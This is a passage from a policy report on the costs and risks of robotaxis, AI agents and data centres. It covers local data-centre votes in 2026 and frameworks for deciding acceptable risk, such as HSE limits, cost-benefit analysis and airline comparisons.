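Figures from the Philippines show growth instead. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing. Firms added about 60,000 workers that year, according to the industry association. Both sets of figures may be right, because the Philippine total includes information technology and other back-office work, and a country can gain jobs from richer ones while the world total falls. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that AI may be making labour easier to trade across borders by making language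 easier to trade. But the growth may not last. The World Bank has warned that the Philippines faces an unusually high risk of AI displacement for its income level (Manila Bulletin, 2025).

Lost work may also include jobs that employers never offer. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated where AI automates work rather than assists workers. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, similarly suggest that AI may be slowing hiring more than it is raising unemployment.

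A list that counts only layoffs would miss much of the cost. For example, it would miss almost all of robotaxis' effect on ride-hailing drivers, because most of them are self-employed and would lose fares before they lost a job. It would be useful to track trips and net earnings per driver, starting before the robotaxis arrive.

### Emergency crews, skills, power and responsibility

The news reports of blocked emergency crews came before San Diego's vote, but they don't give a rate, and a count of incidents tends to rise as a fleet grows. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that monthly counts of self-driving incidents had risen slightly while incidents per mile had fallen, although neither trend was statistically clear. A fire department could measure the problem better by logging the length and cause of every delay on the way to a call, including delays caused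 by human drivers.

Skills can fade when a machine does the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that after doctors in Poland began using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies, their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes at the clinics might explain some of the fall. Loss of skill matters most where the safety plan relies on a person taking over when the system fails.

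Concentrated power harms a city even when the dominant company behaves well. If one company carries most of the city's passengers and the older taxi firms have closed, the city can no longer credibly threaten to end the service. A software fault can also affect a whole fleet on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. A city can roughly measure this harm by tracking the company's market share and the time needed to restore an alternative.

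Someone may also be harmed and find that nobody has to answer for it. It can be difficult to trace an agent's action to one person, and Medsker and Virmani also point to systems that act faster than people can intervene. The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for injured people to prove fault. The problem of accountability is probably smaller for robotaxis than for agents. Cruise owned and ran its cars, so the injured pedestrian and the regulators knew whom to pursue. When an agent empties the wrong account, the user, the business that supplied the agent and the developer of the underlying model can each blame the others.

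### A table for one city

Suppose a city expects a robotaxi fleet to drive 12 million miles a year. At California's recent ratio of rides to miles, that would mean about 1.5 million rides. In the table, "measured" means someone has counted the item directly, "estimated" means someone has calculated it using assumptions, and "unknown" means the city has no usable figure. The table leaves out energy and water.

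| Who | Cost or gain in a year | Compared with | Can anyone undo it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | About 1 crash that sets off the car's own airbags, instead of about 13; cameras record trips | The same miles in human-driven cars | Often not | Crashes estimated from Waymo's rates; privacy loss unknown |
| Disabled riders | Fewer refusals for some; no driver to help with a wheelchair or bags | Taxis, ride-hailing and paratransit | Yes, unless those services shrink | Unknown; personal accounts only |
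| Other road users | 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, instead of 1.49; about 3 a year instead of 18 | Human drivers in the same urban areas | Often not | Rates measured by Teoh and colleagues; yearly totals estimated; effect on cyclists unknown |
| Drivers | Up to 1.5 million lost fares | Present trips and earnings | Partly; fares may return, but lost savings won't | Upper limit estimated; actual loss unknown |
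| Emergency crews | Minutes lost to stalled or badly placed cars | Minutes lost to human drivers | Not if a patient dies | Unknown; crews could log it |
| City budget | Staff time and towing, set against any fees | Present spending and income | Mostly | Unknown; depends partly on whether state law allows fees |

The injury rates in the third row include people inside the cars, so nobody should add that row to the first. The rates also come from four warm cities, so a snowy city such as Minneapolis would have to treat them as estimates until the cars had driven there through a winter.

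There is a little evidence that autonomous cars help disabled riders. Waymo quotes leaders of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas and Epilepsy Foundation Texas, who say the cars give their members more independence. But a company chooses which endorsements to publish, so a city should also ask its own disabled residents, including wheelchair users, who may need a different vehicle.

A very large number of road users each gain a small reduction in risk, while a much smaller number of drivers could lose most of their income. How much harm to tolerate for a given benefit is a separate decision.

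### The cost of not deploying

Saying no, or waiting a year, also has downsides. Waymo reports 0.02 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.22 for human drivers. For the fleet in the table, that is a difference of about 2.4 such crashes a year. Using the same kind of calculation, Waymo estimated that its whole fleet was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days when it was driving over 4 million miles a week.

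These estimates assume that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. If the 12 million robotaxi miles replaced only 6 million human-driven miles, because robotaxis cruise empty or attract people who would have stayed at home, the saving would fall to about one crash a year. If most passengers would otherwise have taken the bus, the saving might disappear. A city can find out by asking riders how they would otherwise have made the trip.

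In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Adkins has a point, because the people a delayed service would have spared can't testify at a hearing.

The harm done by delay doesn't mean that a city should hurry. A delay may be worth the harm it causes, but only if it produces evidence, such as a winter of tests or a baseline count of ambulance delays. The calculation also applies only where a safety record exists. For a new agent or an untested robotaxi company, the benefits of deployment are as uncertain as the harms.

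### The bias towards what is easy to count

Critics of such lists say they favour whatever is easy to count. A crash rate with two decimal places looks more solid than a driver's fear of losing a home, and officials may treat an unknown loss as zero without noticing. Some losses can't be measured at all, such as what a city loses when fewer of its residents talk to one another, even if a survey can count how many of them are lonely.

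The usual argument for listing costs is that decision-makers tend to ignore those nobody has written down. This is persuasive, partly because public debate without a list has its own bias towards vivid stories. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the most power to mobilise them. The researchers recommend that campaigners concentrate on such everyday concerns, so a council should expect to hear more about these than about, say, the cost of leaving a contract.

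The reply works only if the list still shows its unknown entries. Each should include the name of someone who could find out and a date for doing so. Nobody should add the rows into a single total, because the unknowns would then count as zero. Residents should also be able to add entries before officials start measuring, because older passengers, for example, would think to ask whether a driver helps them to the door, and a transport engineer might not.

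## Counting the environmental costs

An AI agent's environmental harms usually occur far from its user, unlike a robotaxi crash, which happens on the streets the taxi serves. The model behind the agent runs in a data centre, a building full of servers that may be in another state. Someone in Boston can have an agent book a holiday without hearing the data centre's cooling fans or seeing the land it occupies.

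### Where the costs fall

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which operators remove with fans, chillers or evaporating water. A large data center takes up land, often farmland, and has backup generators, usually diesel, which make noise and fumes during tests and power cuts. Making the chips also takes energy, water and mined metals, but the environmental effects are mainly near the factories and mines, often on another continent.

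A data centre's noise, fumes, water use and loss of farmland affect the area around it. Its effects on electricity prices spread across the regional grid, and its carbon dioxide emissions affect everyone. The neighbours therefore bear the largest burden per person, in return for whatever jobs and tax revenue the site brings.

Electricity demand from AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency projects that data centres' total use will grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). That would be only about 3% of world demand, but the growth is concentrated in a few places. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* attributes around half of the 2025 increase in US electricity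 use to data centres.

Autonomous AI adds to data centres' energy demand. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but agents, video generators and reasoning models can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text generation. Data centres also handle email and film streaming, so local people can rarely tell how much of a site's demand comes from autonomous AI.

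### A 300-megawatt site

A data centre that can draw 300 megawatts and runs at 80% of that on average would use about 2.1 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 200,000 American homes using 10,500 kilowatt-hours each. A site nearly this large already exists in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than 1,000 residents. Applied Digital's data centre there has two buildings totalling 280 megawatts, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

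Water use depends on the cooling design. Evaporating a litre of water carries away roughly 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that shed all its heat this way would evaporate about 3 billion litres a year, or a little over 2 million US gallons a day. With sealed pipes and dry fans, it would evaporate almost none but use more electricity. Evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather, when farms and gardens need it too, so the yearly average understates demand on those days.

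The public evidence on local water use is much thinner than the evidence on bills, partly because many operators don't publish figures for each site. A town therefore can't learn much from a national average. Opponents who say a site will drain the aquifer and developers who say it will use very little both need to give a figure for the site's water use on its hottest day and compare it with what the local supply can spare.

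### Household bills

A new data centre affects its neighbours' electricity bills in two opposite ways. The extra demand makes the grid run costlier power plants, which raises the wholesale price that generators receive. But much of a household's bill pays for fixed costs such as wires and existing plants, and a large new customer can pay part of those.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that the cost-sharing effect was the stronger one in the United States between 2015 and 2024. Each 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered average residential electricity prices by about 0.4%. Comparing states directly could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers therefore used the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan had given each state to help predict where data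 centres went. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow the highways, and data centres follow the cables. After adjustment for population and economic output, the plan should affect electricity prices only through its effect on where data centres were built.

That last assumption is open to doubt, since a state with long highways may also need long power lines. Simpler comparisons within states show an effect close to zero, so the study is stronger evidence that data centres did not raise bills than that they cut them. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, but they acknowledge that shortages of equipment or unused new capacity could reverse the result. Other evidence on past bills also points to small effects. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper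 that found a small average increase in a subset of counties after their first data centre arrived.

The problem is worse where electricity supply is tight. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to make sure that enough power plants will be available in future. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the 2028–29 auction to data centres, and $29.4 billion over the last four auctions (*Market Monitor Report*, 2026). Utility Dive (2026) reports that capacity costs attributed to data centres made up 9% of PJM's wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026, or about one cent per kilowatt-hour. Much of the cost comes from forecast demand. Utility Dive also reports that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres in the 2027–28 auction was for ones that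 nobody had yet built, so customers could end up paying for capacity to serve buildings that never open.

Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, estimate that data centres have raised wholesale electricity prices by 3% to 5% nationwide, and that the increase could reach 50% by 2028 if companies build the data centres they have proposed and use them heavily. The current estimate doesn't contradict Watten and colleagues, because wholesale power is only part of a household's bill. Data centres seem to have done little to raise bills while grids had spare capacity, and to raise them more when they are built faster than new power plants and lines. A council would therefore learn more from asking about spare capacity on its own grid than from any national average.

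### If the operator brings power or pays for lines

Developers often offer to build their own power supply or to pay for new grid lines. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models versions of both for Texas. It assumes that all 371 projects announced there, totalling 38.9 gigawatts, will be open by 2030, and it uses weather from May to October 2023. The last row of the table below subtracts the whole line charge from the paper's main result. Dollar figures are for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month.

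| Arrangement | Increase per kilowatt-hour | Added to the month's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres share the cost of new lines | 1.64 cents | $16.40 |
| Data centres stay out of the cost sharing | 1.87 cents | $18.70 |
| Companies can also build gas plants beside the data centres | 0.92 cents | $9.20 |
| Data centres pay for all the new lines | 1.12 cents | $11.20 |

Paying for lines helps less than residents might expect, because about two-thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices. Gas plants near the data centres help more, mainly by lowering those prices. The results are not a forecast, because many announced projects will never open. The increase in the first row also ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents with weather from other years.

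The plants in this model feed the shared grid. A site that ran entirely on private power should put less pressure on electricity bills in the region, although it would still compete for gas and turbines. It would also need spare generating capacity to cover breakdowns and swings in demand. The IEA puts the extra at 30% to 70%, so the 300-megawatt site would need 390 to 510 megawatts of gas generation. At about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, typical of an efficient gas plant, it would emit around 800,000 tonnes a year. Its other exhaust would enter the air near the site, so the arrangement that protects the region's bills may be the worst one for people living nearby.

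### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side favouring restriction won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026) sorted the measures for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, in *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

| Kind of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | Passed |
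| Partial ban, such as a ban on large sites only | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Passed |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | Failed |
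| Rezoning or permission for a site | 5 | Ohio 4, Nevada 1 | Failed |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Failed |
| Extra review of large industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Failed |

Redbud Consulting, which runs its own tracker, counted 45 measures with the same single exception (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). Many of the results were lopsided. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters sided against data centres and that citizens' initiatives introduced more than half of the measures. Voters had also chosen restriction in all six local votes earlier in the year. In one of these, Monterey Park, California, passed a ban by 86% to 14% (CP&DR, 2026, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*).

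A measure usually reaches the ballot because people are already angry, so the places that hold such votes are not a random sample. But polls also show wide opposition. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cites one in which only 11% of Americans would support an AI data centre in their community. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an Ohio poll in which 71% favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

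In most places, campaigners and reporters describe similar worries about electricity bills, water, pollution, noise and the loss of farmland. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people he canvassed brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. Fear of higher bills is better founded in the PJM region than in places with spare power, while noise and lost farmland depend on the site. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that some Ohio towns voted before any developer had proposed a project, after watching what happened to their neighbours.

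A moratorium halts new approvals for a fixed time. Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for statewide pauses. Six months is long enough to write a noise rule or commission a groundwater survey, but the pause achieves little if nobody starts that work.

### Jobs and tax revenue

*Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) notes that developers and their supporters promise jobs, economic growth and a larger tax base. Some local officials agree. In Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026), Julie Casteen, the city manager of Coweta, Oklahoma, says the local school district will probably benefit most from the planned sites. Ted Neitzke, the mayor of Port Washington, Wisconsin, worries more about what happens to schools and roads without development.

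Property tax is a serious argument for data centres in a small town with a shrinking budget, because a building full of expensive equipment can bring in a lot of revenue without adding children to the schools. But states often give up revenue to attract these buildings. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres has reached about $1.9 billion, and Ruddock cites a projection of nearly $3.3 billion for the one in Texas. A town can therefore gain money while the state's taxpayers lose it. Employment claims should also count temporary construction jobs separately from permanent ones, and neither figure accounts for jobs that the AI may displace.

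### What a local vote can settle

A binding vote can decide whether a data centre is built on a particular piece of land, because cities and counties control zoning. It can protect a school from noise or keep a field as farmland. But nine of the 41 measures were non-binding.

A town can refuse an AI data center, but it has no vote on whether the company builds in the next county. Refusing may therefore spare residents the noise but not higher power prices. Zhou and colleagues placed the same 5 gigawatts of demand at six different locations in Texas. Once the grid had expanded to serve it, average wholesale prices rose by about the same amount at every location, between $4.10 and $4.60 per megawatt-hour.

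Enough refusals could slow AI development by making sites scarce, but they could also push construction to places with dirtier power or weaker rules. State legislatures and utility regulators usually decide who pays for the grid, so residents worried mainly about bills should raise their concerns there too. Watten and colleagues note that Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought minimum bills or long-term contracts from large new customers, which would protect other customers if the promised demand never appears.

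### Secrecy and the Harwood vote

Rogelberg reports that the mayors of Harwood and neighbouring Fargo signed confidentiality agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025. The project became public in August, and in September Harwood's council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for it. Michael Swartz, a resident, says people learned of the project about three weeks before construction began. Applied Digital says it holds town halls and other meetings well beyond what the law requires.

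Developers have a reason to keep their plans secret at first, since a landowner who knows a rich company needs a particular field will ask for more money. That reason mostly disappears once the company has an option to buy. By then residents may have only weeks to find an engineer, read a grid study and persuade a council that has been talking to the developer for months.

Swartz and his neighbours proposed a charter amendment to require an independent technical review and a public hearing for future large projects. The city would also have had to publish more information and give written findings before approving a project. Voters rejected the amendment by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that it would not have affected the existing site and would have covered other industries too, so the result is weak evidence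 that Harwood likes data centres. Supporters also blamed the defeat on mailers from a coalition that included the chamber of commerce, and on a ballot summary that they thought made the proposal sound burdensome.

The amendment is still a good starting point for other towns. A council could refuse to schedule a hearing until the developer has published the following, at least 60 days ahead:

- peak and yearly electricity use, with the utility's own study of the plants and lines needed to supply it;
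- who pays for those plants and lines if the site opens late, half empty or not at all;
- water use on the hottest day, and where the water comes from;
- the number of generators, their fuel and expected running hours, and the noise at the nearest home and school;
- permanent jobs and local tax revenue, after subtracting every exemption;
- any confidentiality agreement with a public official, including the date it was signed.

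Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, objected that the amendment would have been a financial burden on such a small city. The objection is reasonable, but a city could charge the developer for the independent review and set a size threshold that exempts ordinary businesses. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Those limits would easily exempt a bakery but would cover the 300-megawatt site, which would use 15 times the electricity limit.

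## Deciding how much risk to accept

Acceptable risk is the level of possible harm a society agrees to bear for a given benefit. A council can use a list of expected harms to estimate roughly how many injuries a robotaxi fleet will cause, but it still has to decide whether that number is too high. Regulators often state a limit as each person's yearly chance of dying, which is hard to interpret until someone multiplies it by the number of people exposed to get the expected deaths per year.

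| Each person's yearly risk of death | Expected deaths a year among 10 million people |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 10 |

People have great difficulty telling very small risks apart. *Risk within Reason* gives the example of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Among 10 million people, the first means a hundred deaths a year and the second means one. Anyone who proposes a risk limit should therefore also state the expected deaths.

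### Risks people already run

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, proposed using historical accident records to estimate how much risk is acceptable. He argued that society had balanced benefits against deaths by trial and error, so the records should reflect that balance. He compared the death rates of activities such as mining, driving and flying with their benefits in dollars.

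*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) summarises Chauncey Starr's findings. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and seemed to use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick for other risks. The risk they accepted seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity that was twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous. If the rule about voluntary risk held, a robotaxi would have to be far safer for the cyclist beside it than for the passenger who ordered it.

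Otway and Cohen then repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different rules. For voluntary activities, doubling the benefit multiplied the acceptable risk by only about 3.5. For involuntary activities, it multiplied the acceptable risk by 64, but that curve was fitted to just three points. Small choices of method also moved the points a long way. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Many people who cited Starr's figures left out the caveats he had attached.

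A deeper problem is that people may put up with a risk without agreeing to it. A miner, for example, may have had no other job to take. Otway and Cohen also point out that Americans' disposable income rose about fourfold while their car use rose about sevenfold, so people may have driven more because they could afford to rather than because they found the risk acceptable. There is hardly any history to consult for personal AI agents.

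### Asking people

Another way to decide how much risk to accept is to ask people. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how much risk would be acceptable for each. The members generally thought existing risks were too high, which is evidence against the idea that society had already found the right balance. They tolerated more risk where they saw more benefit, and their answers also depended on qualities such as how new a risk was and how much they dreaded it. *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, a later British study, also describes it as well known that people fear some causes of death considerably more than others.

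Seventy-six civic-minded volunteers can't represent a country, but larger polls rarely measure how much risk people would accept, and most measure support for rules instead. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports an online survey of 1,202 American adults conducted between 30 July and 7 August 2025. In it, 79% favoured requiring AI programs to pass a government-run test before deployment if they would make decisions that significantly affect people's lives, for example in healthcare, banking or hiring. 78% supported government audits of such programs already in use, with a duty to fix any problems.

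Respondents first read a briefing and arguments from both sides, which experts on each side had reviewed. The program's announcement, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports that 59% to 69% found the arguments against these rules convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. Support had barely changed since a similar survey in March 2024, so it seems to be more than a passing reaction to the news.

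One reason for caution is that the sample came from people who had signed up for online panels, though the researchers weighted it to match the population. The survey also compared the proposed approach to the testing of new drugs, which may have made it sound familiar and sensible. Most importantly, support for a test does not imply support for any particular passing score.

People may also disagree about acceptable risk because they expect different things from the technology. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, compared the expectations of the American public with those of Anthropic staff. It found that 39% of US adults and 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean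 summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff were surveyed in August 2026, and that the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The groups therefore seem to differ more in their forecasts than in how they think AI affects jobs. Someone who expects a cure for cancer within four years may reasonably accept more risk than someone who expects a better search engine. A company that proposes its own risk limit is probably relying on the more optimistic forecast, so a regulator should ask what benefits the company is assuming and when it expects them.

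### No worse than a competent human

Comparing a machine with a person doing the same job is simpler, and it suits driverless cars well. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. But crash records cover all drivers, so someone has to estimate how safely the careful ones drive. Even for ordinary drivers, the two San Francisco estimates of the benchmark differed almost sixfold.

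The human level may itself be too dangerous. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or roughly 1 in every 8,700 residents.

Comparing error rates with a human's works less well for software agents. Suppose a clerk makes 5,000 payments a year and sends five of them, or 1 in 1,000, to the wrong account. An agent with the same error rate that makes 50 million payments would make 50,000 mistakes, perhaps all in the same afternoon and for the same reason, which would be a much bigger problem for the bank. A frontier model that helps thousands of users with chemistry at once has no human counterpart to compare it with.

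### Weighing costs against lives

Cost-benefit analysis expresses harms and benefits in money and recommends a safety measure if it is worth more than it costs. *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* says it is very likely the most widely used economic method in the United States for judging technological projects, and that philosophers and environmentalists often criticize it.

Putting a price on death is the step that offends people most. Analysts use the "value of a statistical life", which is the total a large group would pay to remove enough small risks to prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $13 million, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation has used in recent years. Viscusi, who has long studied such estimates, considers those from labour markets a useful guide for regulators. Labour-market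 estimates are based on the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, so they share a weakness of Starr's method, because the workers may have had little choice.

The method can be applied to the vetoed Minneapolis ordinance, which would have put a paid human monitor in every robotaxi. A fleet that drives 12 million miles a year at an average of 15 miles an hour would need 800,000 hours of monitoring, which would cost $13.6 million at $17 an hour. To be worth the money on safety grounds alone, the monitors would have to prevent about one death a year or an equivalent number of injuries. Human drivers have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so at this fleet's mileage they would have about one every four years. Prevented injuries would add to the benefit, but probably not enough to justify the cost.

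The calculation treats the monitors' wages only as a cost, although the ordinance was partly meant to protect jobs. Cost-benefit analysis can show that a measure is an expensive way to save lives, but it doesn't show who should gain or lose. It also tends to give more weight to the wishes of richer people, who can pay more to avoid a risk, unless analysts use the same value for everyone. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends the method but also tells decision-makers to find out what worries the public and why.

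### Britain's limits for tolerable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, combines fixed limits with a judgement about cost. It first developed the approach for nuclear power stations and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001. The approach sorts risks into three regions:

| Region | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What the operator must do |
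|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep it there and take any further cheap precautions |

For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, since they are paid and have some say in whether to take the job. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where a major accident could happen, states that a risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Under British case law, an operator may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test favours safety more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does.

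The duty to keep reducing risk suits software well. If capping its cars' speed outside schools would add only a few seconds per trip, a robotaxi company would have to do it, even if its fleet already met the numerical risk limit. A fixed limit alone would give the company no reason to improve once it met that limit.

One weakness of applying a risk limit to each system separately is that people face more than one hazard. If ten systems each expose the same resident to a risk of 1 in 10,000, all ten may meet the limit, but the resident's total risk is about 1 in 1,000. A regulator therefore has to divide the limit among the systems or set a lower one for each. Engineers also disagree about how well the limits work in practice. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry has used them.

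### When a personal limit and a social limit disagree

A limit on each person's risk can look strict and still leave society badly exposed to disaster. Suppose two systems each affect 10 million people and give each person a 1 in a million risk of death per year. The first, a driverless delivery fleet, kills about ten people a year in separate accidents. The second, software that controls a chemical network, kills nobody in most years but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000. The expected toll is ten deaths a year in both cases.

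HSE's document therefore adds a limit for large accidents. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year at a single major industrial site. The chemical software would exceed this limit and the delivery fleet would not, even though both pose the same risk to each person.

The conflict can also arise when the risk to society is small but the risk to each individual is large. If 20 people live beside a site that gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death, society can expect one death every 50 years, which would barely affect national statistics. But each of those 20 people faces ten times the British limit. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012) explains that analysts calculate both kinds of risk from the same data on how often accidents happen and how many people they hurt. A regulator that has one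 figure can therefore usually ask for the other.

Ordinary people seem to draw a similar distinction. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 48.6% put AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories, but only 24.1% put the risk to themselves that high.

### Airline safety as a standard for AI

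Australians appear to want a very strict limit on AI risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians in which 94% expected AI systems "to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation". The article paraphrases the result without printing the survey question, so "expected" could mean that respondents demand this level of safety or that they think AI will reach it. Few respondents are likely to have known the standard in numbers, which Noetel puts at a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight.

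Noetel says that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, or 30,000 times by AI experts' estimates. The article compares about 150 airline deaths a year with forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, which fits the article's comparison to five large airliners crashing every day. But the article doesn't show how it converts a 2% chance into 600,000 deaths a year, and the conversion depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill.

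More recent forecasts provide a test of the figure. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely an AI catastrophe was that would kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Their median estimate for the period to 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The table expresses these estimates as multiples of the airline toll, assuming a world population of 8.2 billion and spreading the expected deaths over 75 years.

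| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | If a tenth of humanity dies | If everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,500 times | 15,000 times |
| 10% | 7,300 times | 73,000 times |

Noetel's 4,000 falls within this range, but the range is so wide that we can't rely on the figure much. The airline figure is based on recorded accidents (51 in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal), while the AI figure is based on judgements about something that has never happened. Noetel notes that some of the forecasters have done well in prediction tournaments, but nobody can yet check their forecasts for events by 2100.

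The finding that AI is riskier than the airlines is more reliable than the estimate of how much riskier. For AI to match the airlines in this calculation, the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would have to be below about 1 in 73,000. Someone could believe it is that low, but the median expert puts it far higher. The comparison concerns the most capable models and what people might do with them, and does not show whether a particular robotaxi or booking agent is as safe as a plane.

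In another study, by the same university and MIT, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of AI risk. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that they thought 18 of the 24 were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years without further action. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A huge cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone, so these percentages can't be used in the airline calculation. The researchers also warn against adding them up, since the categories overlap.

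The number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to 5 when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, which is a more useful result for a regulator. The British approach would require a developer to take such precautions whatever the numerical limit, and to stop if the remaining risk was still unacceptable.

The Queensland survey also asked about trade-offs. Eighty per cent of respondents said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half said they would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The choices were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many people would give up a lot to avoid a small chance of disaster.

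### The cost of waiting

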